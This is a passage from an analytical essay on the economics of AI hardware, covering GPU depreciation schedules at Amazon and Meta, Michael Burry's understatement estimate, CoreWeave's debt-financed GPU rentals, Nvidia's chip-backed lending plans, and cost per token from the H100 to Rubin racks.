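|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 0 | 4.8 |

Amazon uses straight-line depreciation for servers but front-loads most of the cost of its films and television programmes, because people watch them most when they are new. GPU earnings can follow a similar pattern. In the earlier example, the H100 bought in 2023 earns half of its six-year total in the first two years. The front-loaded method would charge 52% of its cost in those years, compared with 33% under straight-line depreciation.

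If a company bought $100 billion of servers every year, all of these methods would eventually produce the same annual depreciation charge. With a six-year straight-line life, the company would charge a sixth of the last six years' purchases each year, or $100 billion out of $600 billion. With a four-year life, it would charge a quarter of $400 billion, which is also $100 billion.

When purchases grow, the newest servers make up more of the fleet, and six-year straight-line depreciation gives the lowest charge for those servers. The next table shows yearly depreciation as a share of that year's purchases for a company whose purchases have grown at a steady rate for at least six years.

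| Yearly growth in purchases | Straight-line, 6 years | Straight-line, 4 years | Front-loaded, 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 61% | 74% | 73% |
| 50% | 46% | 60% | 60% |

Amazon's servers and networking equipment, measured at original cost, grew by 52% in 2025. A company that had grown that fast for years would be recording depreciation of less than half its current spending on equipment. While it keeps growing, straight-line depreciation gives it higher reported profits than front-loaded depreciation would. Once spending levels off, depreciation keeps rising until it matches spending, even if revenue has stopped growing too.

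Depreciation is already rising much faster than revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Hudson Labs, it was 11% of AWS sales in the first quarter of 2024, 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. The operating margin was about 38% at both the start and end of that period, so savings elsewhere or higher prices have so far offset the increase. Meta (2026) expected infrastructure costs, including higher depreciation, to account for most of its growth in expenses for the year.

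These charges don't yet include some of the equipment that companies have paid for. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, made this point at a June 2026 seminar, as 鲍 reported in *“大空头”查诺斯：当前AI产业链存在巨大“财务不匹配”*. Chipmakers book revenue immediately, whereas cloud companies record chips and unfinished data centres as construction in progress and start depreciating them only when they go into service. Chanos compared this with the internet boom. Operating profits of the S&P 500 companies rose 30% between 1998 and 2000, then fell 40% in 2001, when orders collapsed but depreciation continued.

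### Michael Burry's $176 billion

The best-known critic of these book lives is Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 he estimated that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that they spread the cost of Nvidia-based equipment over five or six years, but that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the equipment's economic life is two or three years.

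For the missing depreciation to reach $176 billion by the end of 2028, the companies would have to buy about $235 billion of equipment a year. This assumes that they buy the same amount every year from 2026 to 2028, spread evenly over each year, and book it over six years although it lasts three. Each year, they would charge a sixth of the price as depreciation when they should charge a third, leaving out a sixth. By the end of 2028, the purchases from 2026, 2027 and 2028 would be 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 years old on average, so the missing depreciation would be (2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 6, or 0.75 times one year's purchases. In a rougher calculation, Friedman assumes purchases of more than $600 billion over a few years and gets a similar result, with depreciation $50 billion to $60 billion a year too low.

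The same model shows how much the result depends on the three-year life. The table keeps purchases at $235 billion a year and changes only how the companies should have depreciated them.

| Correct way to charge the cost | Depreciation understated, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|
| Straight-line over 3 years | $176 billion |
| Straight-line over 4 years | $88 billion |
| Straight-line over 5 years | $35 billion |
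| Front-loaded over 6 years | $98 billion |

If the equipment lasts five years instead of three, four-fifths of the understatement disappears. But even if all of it lasts six years, charging more of the cost in the early years would still add $98 billion to depreciation over the period. Burry could therefore be wrong about how long GPUs last and still be right that reported profits are too high. The size of the understatement depends on what each company bought and when. *The Useful Life Question*, an essay for institutional investors, warns against dollar estimates that don't match each year's hardware to its owner's depreciation schedule.

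Nvidia replied that its customers use book lives of four to six years, based on how long their chips have lasted and how heavily they use them, according to the National Law Review. This is weak evidence on its own, because Burry disputes those same book lives. Operating records and GPU rental prices are better evidence.

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said at a conference on November 18, 2026, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The research firm Alpine Macro had made the same argument a year earlier, estimating that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch (Fortune, 2025). That speedup lowers the cost of a token on an old chip, but the chip's rental price still depends on how much faster new chips have become.

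The market for less urgent work may matter more. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes an A100 that a company buys in 2021 for training, moves to fast inference in 2024 and later uses for large batches of non-urgent requests. For these batches, a busy old GPU can produce tokens more cheaply than a new one that is partly idle.

Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, uses the rents of older chips to argue against Burry. A100s still rent for well over their running costs after six years, which is hard to reconcile with a life of two or three. At the June seminar, the technology investor Val Zlatev said that a GPU's economic life was definitely not two years but might be six, rather than the ten that Chanos had assumed for its physical life. However, the shortage of new chips has raised rents in 2026, so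 current rents don't show how long an old chip would stay profitable in a normal market.

Burry held to his position in October 2026, when he compared the argument that AI chips have long lives with what investors said during the computer boom of the 1960s, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Инвестор, предсказавший кризис 2008 года, сравнил ажиотаж вокруг Nvidia с «компьютерным пузырём»*.

Some of the dispute comes from different definitions of a chip's life. According to Tully, Chris Brightman, who also thinks five or six years is too long, counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the cost of acquiring it. By that standard, a GPU can be obsolete while it still earns several times its running cost. An owner who has already paid for such a GPU would keep using it, and book life is supposed to cover the years of use.

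### What Rajgopal asks of both sides

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) thinks the debate mixes up three questions: whether companies depreciate their chips too slowly, how much they must spend just to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. He argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is worthwhile.

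The evidence on A100s supports a useful life of about six years, rather than Burry's two or three, though no H100 is old enough yet to show whether it will last as long. But Rajgopal also writes that companies should ideally charge depreciation in step with the value a chip brings in. If rents fall steadily, straight-line depreciation charges too little at first, even when the book life is correct. Nadella's argument about software doesn't address this objection, because it concerns how long a chip stays useful, not when it brings in revenue.

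The amount a company must spend to keep up with its rivals is separate from depreciation. Rajgopal takes this idea from the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote in 1986 that owners should subtract from profit whatever a business must spend to maintain its competitive position and sales volume. If computing keeps getting cheaper by 30% a year, then after six years a company can replace an old server's computing power for 12% of its original price, far less than the depreciation it has charged. But its rivals will also have bought newer chips by then, and matching them could cost more than the depreciation. Neither Burry's figure nor Nvidia's reply shows which case applies to Meta or Amazon.

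Correct depreciation can also hide a poor return. Suppose a $40,000 GPU earns $6,667 a year after running costs and lasts six years. Straight-line depreciation is also $6,667 a year, so the accounts never show a loss, but an owner whose capital costs 10% would have needed $9,184 a year to break even. By contrast, the H100 bought in 2023 paid for itself within two years and would have been a good investment whichever book life its owner chose.

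Rajgopal used public data to estimate Meta's fleet of AI chips, to see how much an outsider can learn about these questions. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He picked Meta because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it owns. It also doesn't rent computing power to others, which makes its accounts easier to read.

This also makes market prices a poor guide to what Meta's chips are worth. For chips that rank advertisements, Rajgopal thinks the right measure is value in use, meaning what they will earn inside the company, discounted to today. Outsiders can't see this value because it depends on managers' forecasts, and because the chips earn money together with Meta's software, data and engineers, so it is hard to say how much of the revenue comes from one GPU. Rents and prices for used chips can serve only as a cross-check. A large gap between them and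 the value in the accounts would be a warning sign.

### When US rules force a write-down

A company doesn't have to reduce the value of its GPUs in its accounts whenever their market price falls. US rules require a write-down only if the total undiscounted cash the company expects from using and eventually selling the GPUs is less than their book value, which is the original cost minus depreciation so far. The company then writes them down to fair value, which is what a buyer would pay for them. International rules use discounted cash flows, so they can require a write-down sooner.

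An H100 bought for $40,000 in October 2023 and depreciated over six years had a book value of $26,667 in October 2025. At that month's rent of $1.70 an hour, it was earning about $7,970 a year after running costs. If the owner expected that rent to last for the remaining four years, the H100 passed the US impairment test, because its expected earnings of about $31,900 exceeded its book value. The test does not discount future earnings. A buyer who wanted a 10% return would have paid only about $25,300 for them, which is less than the book value.

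If the owner instead expected the rent to fall by 18% a year, as the A100's has, the H100 would bring in only about $21,900 over the four years. It would then fail the impairment test unless the owner also expected to sell it for at least $4,800 at the end. Its fair value to a buyer who wanted a 10% return would be about $18,000, so the write-down would be about $8,700. The result depends on managers' forecasts of future rents, and Rajgopal warns that such forecasts tend to be optimistic.

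Companies usually test assets for impairment in groups that earn money together. A company that mainly rents out GPUs has few other earnings to cover a fall in rents. Meta's chips support a large advertising business. If Meta tests the chips together with that business, a fall in GPU rents is unlikely to force a write-down while the advertising is profitable.

However, a company that decides to stop using equipment early has to charge the remaining cost over the shorter time left, even if the equipment would pass the test. Amazon charged $920 million this way for early retirements at the end of 2024, a year in which it reported no material write-downs.

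## CoreWeave: borrowing against GPUs

Amazon and Meta can absorb a mistake about how long a server will last, because shopping and advertising bring in cash whatever happens to GPU rents. CoreWeave has no such business. It buys Nvidia GPUs mostly with borrowed money, installs them in largely leased data centres, and rents them to AI companies on multi-year contracts. Customers' payments have to cover running costs, interest and loan repayments before CoreWeave earns anything for its shareholders.

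CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, the longest book life Amazon uses. The table shows how depreciation and interest affected CoreWeave's second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026).

| | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,212 million | $2,575 million |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $560 million (46% of revenue) | $1,393 million (54%) |
| Net interest | $267 million (22%) | $640 million (25%) |
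| Net loss | $290 million | $626 million |

CoreWeave earned $1,510 million before depreciation, interest, tax and share-based pay in the 2026 quarter, or 59% of revenue. Depreciation and interest together came to $2,033 million. A book life of four years instead of six would have added up to $700 million to depreciation and more than doubled the pre-tax loss of $564 million.

CoreWeave's revenue reached $3,661 million in the third quarter, but its interest expense rose to $846 million and its net loss to $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

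At the end of June CoreWeave owed $35.1 billion, up from $21.4 billion six months earlier, and had $5.0 billion of shareholders' equity. It was paying roughly 8% a year on that debt. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company's average cost of debt fell by more than three percentage points during 2025, which saves about $700 million a year.

CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but it hasn't yet earned, had grown to $132.5 billion by the third quarter. CoreWeave would need nine years to earn that much at its third-quarter rate, but its average contract at the end of 2025 ran for five years. Much of the backlog must therefore be for GPUs that CoreWeave hasn't yet bought or switched on. The company plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, nearly three times the revenue it expects for the year.

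These figures come from a small number of customers. Microsoft alone provided 62% of revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's IPO prospectus. The backlog was more spread out by the end of 2025, when no customer accounted for more than 35% of it, compared with 85% a year earlier.

### One loan and one GPU

In the first quarter of 2026 CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion delayed draw term loan called DDTL 4.0. A borrower takes this kind of loan in stages, typically as equipment arrives. The loan is non-recourse, so if the borrower stops paying, the lenders can seize the collateral but can't pursue the rest of the company. Its investment-grade rating means that the rating agency considers a default unlikely. Part of the loan has a fixed interest rate, and the rest has a rate 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans secured on US government debt.

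Non-recourse loans still made up only $3.7 billion of CoreWeave's debt at the end of June, or about a tenth. For the rest, lenders have a claim on the company itself.

A loan of this type usually starts with a customer signing a contract to pay for a number of GPUs for several years, whether or not it uses them. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary that owns the GPUs and receives the customer's payments, and the subsidiary borrows against both. The payments go first to running costs, then to interest and principal, and CoreWeave gets the rest. By the time the contract ends, the loan is fully or almost fully repaid.

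An example with one GPU shows how the money is split. The GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000, as in the earlier examples. Lenders provide $34,000 and CoreWeave provides $6,000. The interest rate is 6.25%, which would be the rate on the floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0 if SOFR were 4%. The customer pays $1.50 an hour around the clock for five years, and running costs are $0.40 an hour.

The GPU then brings in $9,636 a year after running costs. Repaying $34,000 over five years takes $8,126 a year, by the same mortgage formula as before. That leaves CoreWeave $1,510 a year, or $7,550 over the whole contract. After subtracting the $6,000 of its own money, CoreWeave has made $1,550, a return of about 8% a year before paying for sales staff or a head office.

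At that point CoreWeave has paid off the debt and owns a five-year-old GPU. Most of the profit depends on what it can do with the GPU.

### Finding a second customer

The next table covers the same GPU for three more years. In cases where the GPU returns to the open market, it does paid work 70% of the time.

| After the first contract | Earned in years 6 to 8 | Total profit over 8 years |
|---|---|---|
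| Nobody rents the GPU | $0 | $1,550 |
| $0.70 an hour, 70% utilisation | $5,520 | $7,070 |
| $1.04 an hour, 70% utilisation | $11,770 | $13,320 |
| $1.43 an hour, around the clock | $26,940 | $28,490 |

The lenders get their money back in every row. For CoreWeave, the best case is worth eighteen times the worst.

In the last row, the customer renews at 5% below the old price. CoreWeave told investors about a similar renewal in November 2025, when it said a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had signed a new contract two quarters before the old one expired, at a price within 5% of the original. The A100 contract it signed in August 2026, which runs until 2029, is stronger evidence of a long useful life because those chips are older. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that prices for earlier GPU generations were as high as they had been years ago, or higher, and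 that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out".

These statements come from CoreWeave, which borrows heavily and so has an incentive to publicise its best renewals. They also date from a GPU shortage. The net value of CoreWeave's property and equipment rose by half in the first six months of 2026 alone, so most of its GPUs are much newer than the ones in these contracts. If the newer GPUs' contracts also run for about five years, most will come up for renewal around 2030 or later, and nobody knows how scarce GPUs will be then.

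### Nvidia and the banks

Nvidia wants lenders to count on those later years too. In August 2026 it announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield and other investment firms, as Fortune (2026) reported. The plan relies on loans secured on Nvidia's chips and is modeled on aircraft leasing, where lenders trust that another airline will lease a plane if the first one fails.

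Reuters interviewed bankers and credit managers, some of them anonymously, for *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Gulf Times, 2026). They doubted that the chips could serve as long-term collateral and wanted stronger guarantees than Nvidia had first offered. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management called Wall Street "much more conservative" than Nvidia, which claims that its most specialised chips can earn revenue for ten years. Nvidia replied that its computing power is durable and can support long-term financing, and that its partners assess each deal for themselves.

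Three weeks later, Jensen Huang was still making the case. He called the risk of Nvidia's chips "the lowest" of any asset and said they would stay productive for seven to eight years, whereas most lenders assume four (Blake, 2026, *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal*).

The length of the loan sets the rent a customer has to pay. The table shows the lowest rent that covers running costs and repayments when the $34,000 loan from the example is spread over different periods, assuming the customer pays for every hour.

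| Repayment period | Yearly payment | Rent needed per hour | Still owed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12,780 | $1.86 | $0 |
| 4 years | $9,870 | $1.53 | $0 |
| 5 years | $8,130 | $1.33 | $0 |
| 6 years | $6,970 | $1.20 | $6,560 |
| 8 years | $5,530 | $1.03 | $14,710 |
| 10 years | $4,670 | $0.93 | $19,560 |

Extending the loan from five years to eight cuts the rent by 30 cents an hour, or about eight cents per million tokens for a GPU that produces 1,000 tokens a second. Lower rent would help Nvidia sell more chips. But if a lender agrees to eight years and the customer's contract lasts only five, the lender is still owed $14,710 when the contract ends, with only a used GPU as security. At 70% utilisation, that GPU would have to rent for $1.30 an hour to cover the remaining payments. Six-year-old A100s now rent for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, so some would fall short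 even in today's tight market.

A residual-value guarantee is meant to cover this gap. The guarantor promises that the chip will be worth at least a set amount on a set date and pays the difference if it isn't. Nvidia has said that its guarantee in some deals could be no more than 25%, but it is unclear from the two reports what the 25% is a percentage of. If it is the chip's original price, the lender in the eight-year example is guaranteed $10,000, about two-thirds of what it is owed. If it is the expected residual value, as Blake describes it, and the parties expected the chip to be worth the $14,710 still owed, the lender is guaranteed only $3,680.

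Three bankers outside the original group told Reuters that Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal or find investment-grade customers whose payments would cover the debt. Another source said that loans worth tens of billions of dollars, then in preparation, were likely to have strong guarantees and contracts. So banks do not yet seem willing to lend against the chips without a guarantee or a creditworthy customer.

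Guarantees also move the risk to Nvidia rather than remove it. *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on company filings, puts Nvidia's residual-value guarantees at $105 billion. They end when the counterparty obtains a credit rating, which suggests they make up for a borrower's weak credit as much as they support hardware prices. If GPU prices collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees just as its sales of new chips were falling.

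### Why four years and six can both be right

Both sides have a commercial motive, but they are also answering different questions. A lender earns only interest. If the GPU runs for ten years, CoreWeave keeps the extra income, but if the GPU becomes worthless after four, the lender may lose part of the loan. The lender therefore needs to know how long the GPU will earn money even if things go badly, while an accountant needs to know how long it will most likely be used. A four-year loan and a six-year book life are both sensible for a chip that will probably last six years but might be obsolete after four.

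After five years on a six-year schedule, the example GPU has a book value of $6,667 and no debt, and the accounts show a total profit of about $8,220. If nobody rents or buys the GPU after that, CoreWeave has to write off the $6,667, and the profit shrinks to the $1,550 it made in cash. The lenders lose nothing, since they have already been repaid. Four-fifths of the reported profit therefore assumes that the chip is still useful in its sixth year.

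The drawback of a short loan is that CoreWeave can borrow less against each GPU. A GPU rented at $1.50 an hour earns too little to repay $34,000 in three years. It could support a loan of only about $25,600, and CoreWeave would have to provide the other $14,400 itself.

### When a customer stops paying

The contract protects CoreWeave and its lenders from falling rents only as long as the customer can pay. If the customer in the example fails after three years, the subsidiary still owes $14,850 and needs $8,126 a year for two more years. If it can re-rent the GPU at $1.70 an hour, the H100's low point in October 2025, with 70% utilisation, it earns $7,970 a year, slightly less than it needs. At $1.20 it earns $4,910, and the lenders or CoreWeave must cover the shortfall.

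These two problems are likely to occur together, because an AI company is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when GPU rents are low and other customers are asking for discounts. Aircraft lenders face the same combination in a recession, but their collateral loses value more slowly because new aircraft don't halve the cost of flying every two years.

CoreWeave has some protection. Microsoft's finances make it unlikely to default. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. Customers also pay in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that these advances exceeded the cash CoreWeave's operations produced in the third quarter, and it describes customers as a key lender to the company. Advances reduce the need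 for bank loans, but they also mean CoreWeave has spent part of the rent before the GPUs start running.

Delays can hurt CoreWeave even when all its customers can pay. Some contracts start only when it delivers the GPUs, so if a building is finished late, those customers start paying later while CoreWeave still owes interest on its existing debt. CoreWeave also warns in its annual filing, quoted in *Primary documents*, that it expects to sign long-term power contracts for new sites before it has customers for them.

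If lenders refused to finance any more GPUs, CoreWeave could still repay the loans matched to customer contracts from those contracts, and would mainly stop growing. Its unsecured debt is more exposed. In the second quarter of 2026 it raised more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and convertible bonds, which have no GPUs or contracts pledged to them. Holders of that debt depend on what is left after secured lenders are paid, and in the example little is left until CoreWeave finds a second customer for the GPU. CoreWeave could also repay old bonds by selling new ones, but *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November the company ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being. One analyst quoted in the article called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", although its quarterly revenue had grown by 168%.

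## From the H100 to the GB300: how new GPUs lower the cost per token

CoreWeave's chance of finding a second customer for a five-year-old GPU depends on how much more cheaply a new one produces tokens. Published figures for the improvement range from 1.5 to 67 times. Much of the spread comes from differences in how fast the chips serve each user and whether the comparison is per chip, per watt or per dollar.

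### Throughput against speed per user

An operator sets a GPU's speed mainly by choosing the batch size. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares a large batch to a bus, which carries many people slowly and cheaply, and a small one to a race car. The table applies the earlier formula to an H100 running Llama 3 8B for users with 8,000-token conversations, assuming perfect software and a price of $2 an hour.

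| Users at once | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens | Arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 | $2.83 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 166 | 660 | $0.84 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 102 | 1,640 | $0.34 | 3.3% |
| 60 | 42 | 2,550 | $0.22 | 5.2% |

Each row shows one tradeoff between the H100's throughput and its speed per user. The last column is so low because decode has a low arithmetic intensity, meaning it does few calculations for each byte it reads from memory. An H100 can do 295 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, but decode for a single user does only about one per byte, since it does two calculations with each two-byte weight. Prefill on a 1,000-token prompt does about 1,000 per byte, so its speed is limited by arithmetic.

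A bigger batch raises the intensity of decode, but each user also adds a gigabyte of KV cache to read. With conversations this long, the intensity therefore can't rise above 19 calculations per byte, however many users join. Even an H100 with unlimited memory would leave more than 90% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

A new GPU therefore lowers the cost of decode mainly through its memory. Smaller number formats also help, because a chip reads a 4-bit weight four times as fast as a 16-bit one.

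### Erdil's model and the limit on speed

Operators can also speed up decode by splitting a model across several GPUs, so that each one reads only part of the weights. The GPUs then have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes time. Erdil adds this delay to the formula. When enough users are waiting to keep the chips busy, and conversations are short, a decode step on G GPUs takes

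> time per step = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√G − 1) + p × N ÷ (G × B)

The 4 is the number of exchanges per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights. On eight H100s a step takes 6.4 milliseconds, so each user gets 156 tokens a second. The speed peaks at 236 tokens a second with 26 GPUs. With 100 GPUs it drops to 162, because the extra GPUs add more exchange time than they save elsewhere. Erdil calculates that each token costs roughly three times as much at the maximum speed as at the cheapest setting.

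The same formula can be used to estimate how much speed each new generation adds. A GB300 reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second, 2.4 times as much as an H100, which raises the maximum speed for this model from 236 to 333 tokens a second. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 2.8 times the GB300's bandwidth and would reach about 510. Halving the delay between GB300s would give almost the same speed without faster memory. Rubin also shortens this delay, because its GPUs send fewer messages back and forth when they exchange data.

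A 40% or 50% gain in maximum speed can produce the much larger ratios that chip companies advertise when the chips are compared at a speed the older one can barely reach. On Llama 3 8B, at 42 tokens a second per user, a GB300 can serve 164 users and an H100 can serve 60, a ratio of 2.7. At 190 tokens a second, the GB300 can serve 24 users and the H100 only one.

### What InferenceX measured

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, the most widely used public test of these curves. A full run of the version that Patel and colleagues describe uses close to 1,000 GPUs. It tests open models at many batch sizes and several prompt and answer lengths, and the team repeats the tests as software improves. Nvidia and AMD lend the chips and their engineers help tune them, so an ordinary operator will probably get lower performance.

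In May 2026, Xie and colleagues reported that the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, had 20 times the H100's throughput per GPU at 40 tokens a second per user and 100 times at 120. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.36 an hour, about twice the H100's $1.17, so the GB300 produces about 10 times as many tokens per dollar at the lower speed and 50 times as many at the higher one.

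Part of the gain comes from using lower-precision numbers. Patel and colleagues found that the GB300 led the H100 by up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit weights and the H100 used 8-bit ones. The lead fell to 65 times when both used 8-bit weights.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* directly gives the cost per million tokens for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. The table shows this cost at three speeds per user.

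| Speed per user | H100 | GB200 | GB200's gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 times |
| Medium | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 times |
| Fast | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 times |

InferenceX costs like these can look very low because they count the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's cost at $0.052 per million tokens at a slow speed, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Dividing the whole cost by the answer's tokens alone gives $0.47 per million.

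The racks do so well on DeepSeek-R1 partly because most of the model's layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one more that all tokens share. In a batch of 320 users, each of the 256 therefore handles an average of ten tokens each time the GPU reads its weights. To make good use of each read, the operator has to pool thousands of users, which is easier on 72 linked GPUs than on a server with eight.

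The B300 is essentially the same GPU as the GB300 but comes in servers of eight instead of racks of 72, so comparing the two shows the effect of the rack. On DeepSeek-R1 at a medium speed, a million tokens cost $0.366 on the B300 and $0.135 on the GB300. At the fastest of the three speeds, the costs are almost equal because the batches are too small to benefit from 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* shows a similar pattern for another open model, where the rack's advantage shrinks from four times to 1.3 times.

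The rack can even cost more per token. At 200 tokens a second per user on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists $1.41 per million tokens for the B300, $2.10 for the GB300 and $5.92 for the GB200. In the site's test with long coding sessions, neither the B300 nor the GB300 reaches that speed.

### Rubin and Helios

Nvidia introduced its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a way to get more tokens from scarce electricity. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, the company promised ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 and a tenth of the cost per token. CoreWeave measured the tenfold gain per megawatt on DeepSeek-R1.

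Ibarra, Shan and Nishball point out in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026) that CoreWeave compared Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. They found much smaller gains when they compared Rubin with Nvidia's older racks running July 2026 software. They put the hourly cost at $3.57 for a Rubin GPU and $2.36 for a GB300.

| Older system and model | Tokens a second per user | Unit of comparison | Rubin's gain |
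|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 with 2025 software, DeepSeek-R1 | 150 | Per megawatt | 10 times |
| GB200 with 2025 software, DeepSeek-R1 | 150 | Per dollar | Nearly 8 times |
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 100 | Per dollar | 1.5 times |
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1 | 200 to 250 | Per dollar | 3 times |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 100 | Per megawatt | About 2 times |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | 300 | Per megawatt | 5.4 times |
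| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | 300 | Per dollar | 5 times |
| GB300, Kimi K3 | 50 | Per kilowatt | 11 times |
| GB300, Kimi K3 | 50 | Per GPU | 28 times |
| GB300, Kimi K3 | 50 | Per dollar | 19 times |

The Kimi K3 rows use provisional results that NVIDIA (2026) published in November from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark. Thirty-two Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens a second using 101 kilowatts, while 48 GB300s produced 2,210 tokens a second using 60 kilowatts. At SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, a million tokens cost $0.77 on Rubin and $14.24 on the GB300.

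This test uses AI agents, which reread a growing history as they work. A typical history grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Because the weights and histories take up so much memory, the GB300s could serve only 48 conversations at the required speed, or one per GPU, while the Rubin system served 1,024. At a slower speed the GB300s could run larger batches, and the gap would probably be smaller.

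In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gave even higher figures for agents, with up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and a 35-fold reduction in cost per token. NVIDIA says the first figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. It is odd that the improvement in cost is larger than the improvement per megawatt, because Ibarra and colleagues find that Rubin's advantage is slightly smaller per dollar than per megawatt. NVIDIA may be using different prices from theirs, or the two maximums may occur at different speeds.

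AMD's competitor to Rubin is Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Rubin, which would make each token up to 23% cheaper. The estimate combines results at slow, medium and fast speeds on an older Kimi model, and relies on AMD's projections of the two systems' hourly costs. Ibarra and colleagues' figures imply that Rubin produces DeepSeek-R1's answers for about $3.06 per million tokens at 300 tokens a second per user. With the full 30% advantage, Helios would produce them for about $2.35, though a discount of about a quarter from Nvidia would eliminate the difference.

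### Why an H100 still rents for half as much as a B200

On Ornn in September 2026, an H100 cost 49% as much as a B200, which has about the same memory bandwidth as a GB300. Nobody would pay that much for an H100 if a new GPU were 20 or 100 times as useful.

The price makes more sense for small models. In the Llama 3 8B example, at 42 tokens a second per user, a GB300 does the work of 2.7 H100s but costs twice as much to own as one H100, so its tokens are only about 26% cheaper. A B200 would have nearly the same advantage over the H100, because the batch still fits in its memory. Customers also rent GPUs for training and other work that InferenceX doesn't measure, and some have turned to old chips because new ones are in short supply.

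Large models are much harder to serve on the H100. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, so storing them alone would take 19 H100s. Six Rubin GPUs could hold them, or four with a new format that uses about three bits per weight. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* notes that GPUs of the H100's generation struggle to serve Kimi K3 at all. If customers move to models of this size, H100s could lose much of their inference work long before they wear out.

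### When to switch off an old GPU

An owner with spare power and space can ignore what an old GPU originally cost. The GPU should keep running as long as its revenue exceeds its running cost, unless somebody offers more for it than it is likely to earn.

An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour brings in far more than the $0.40 an hour it costs to run. If its rent falls by 18% a year, it will take nearly ten years to reach $0.40. At 30% a year, it will take a little over five, and an H100 bought in late 2023 will then be more than eight years old.

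An H100 can fail the same test for a particular kind of work. Running costs are about a third of its $1.17 an hour, or about $0.20 of the $0.59 it costs to produce a million DeepSeek-R1 tokens at the slow speed. A GB200 produces those tokens for $0.082, including its purchase price. If competition pushed the price of tokens down to that level, owners would lose money serving DeepSeek-R1 on H100s even if the chips were free, so they would have to use the H100s for other work.

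When power is scarce, an old GPU also takes up electricity that a new one could use. The owner should then replace it if

> (new revenue − new full cost) ÷ new kilowatts > (old revenue − old running cost) ÷ old kilowatts

All revenues and costs are per hour. The new chip's full cost includes its purchase price, whereas the owner has already paid for the old chip.

In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn and a B200 for about $6.70. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour. If customers rent both chips around the clock, the H100 earns $2.88 an hour after running costs, or $2.22 per kilowatt, and the B200 earns $4.97 an hour after all its costs, or $2.76 per kilowatt. The owner should therefore replace the H100, even though it brings in eight times its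 running cost. In a one-megawatt building, the switch is worth about $4.8 million a year.

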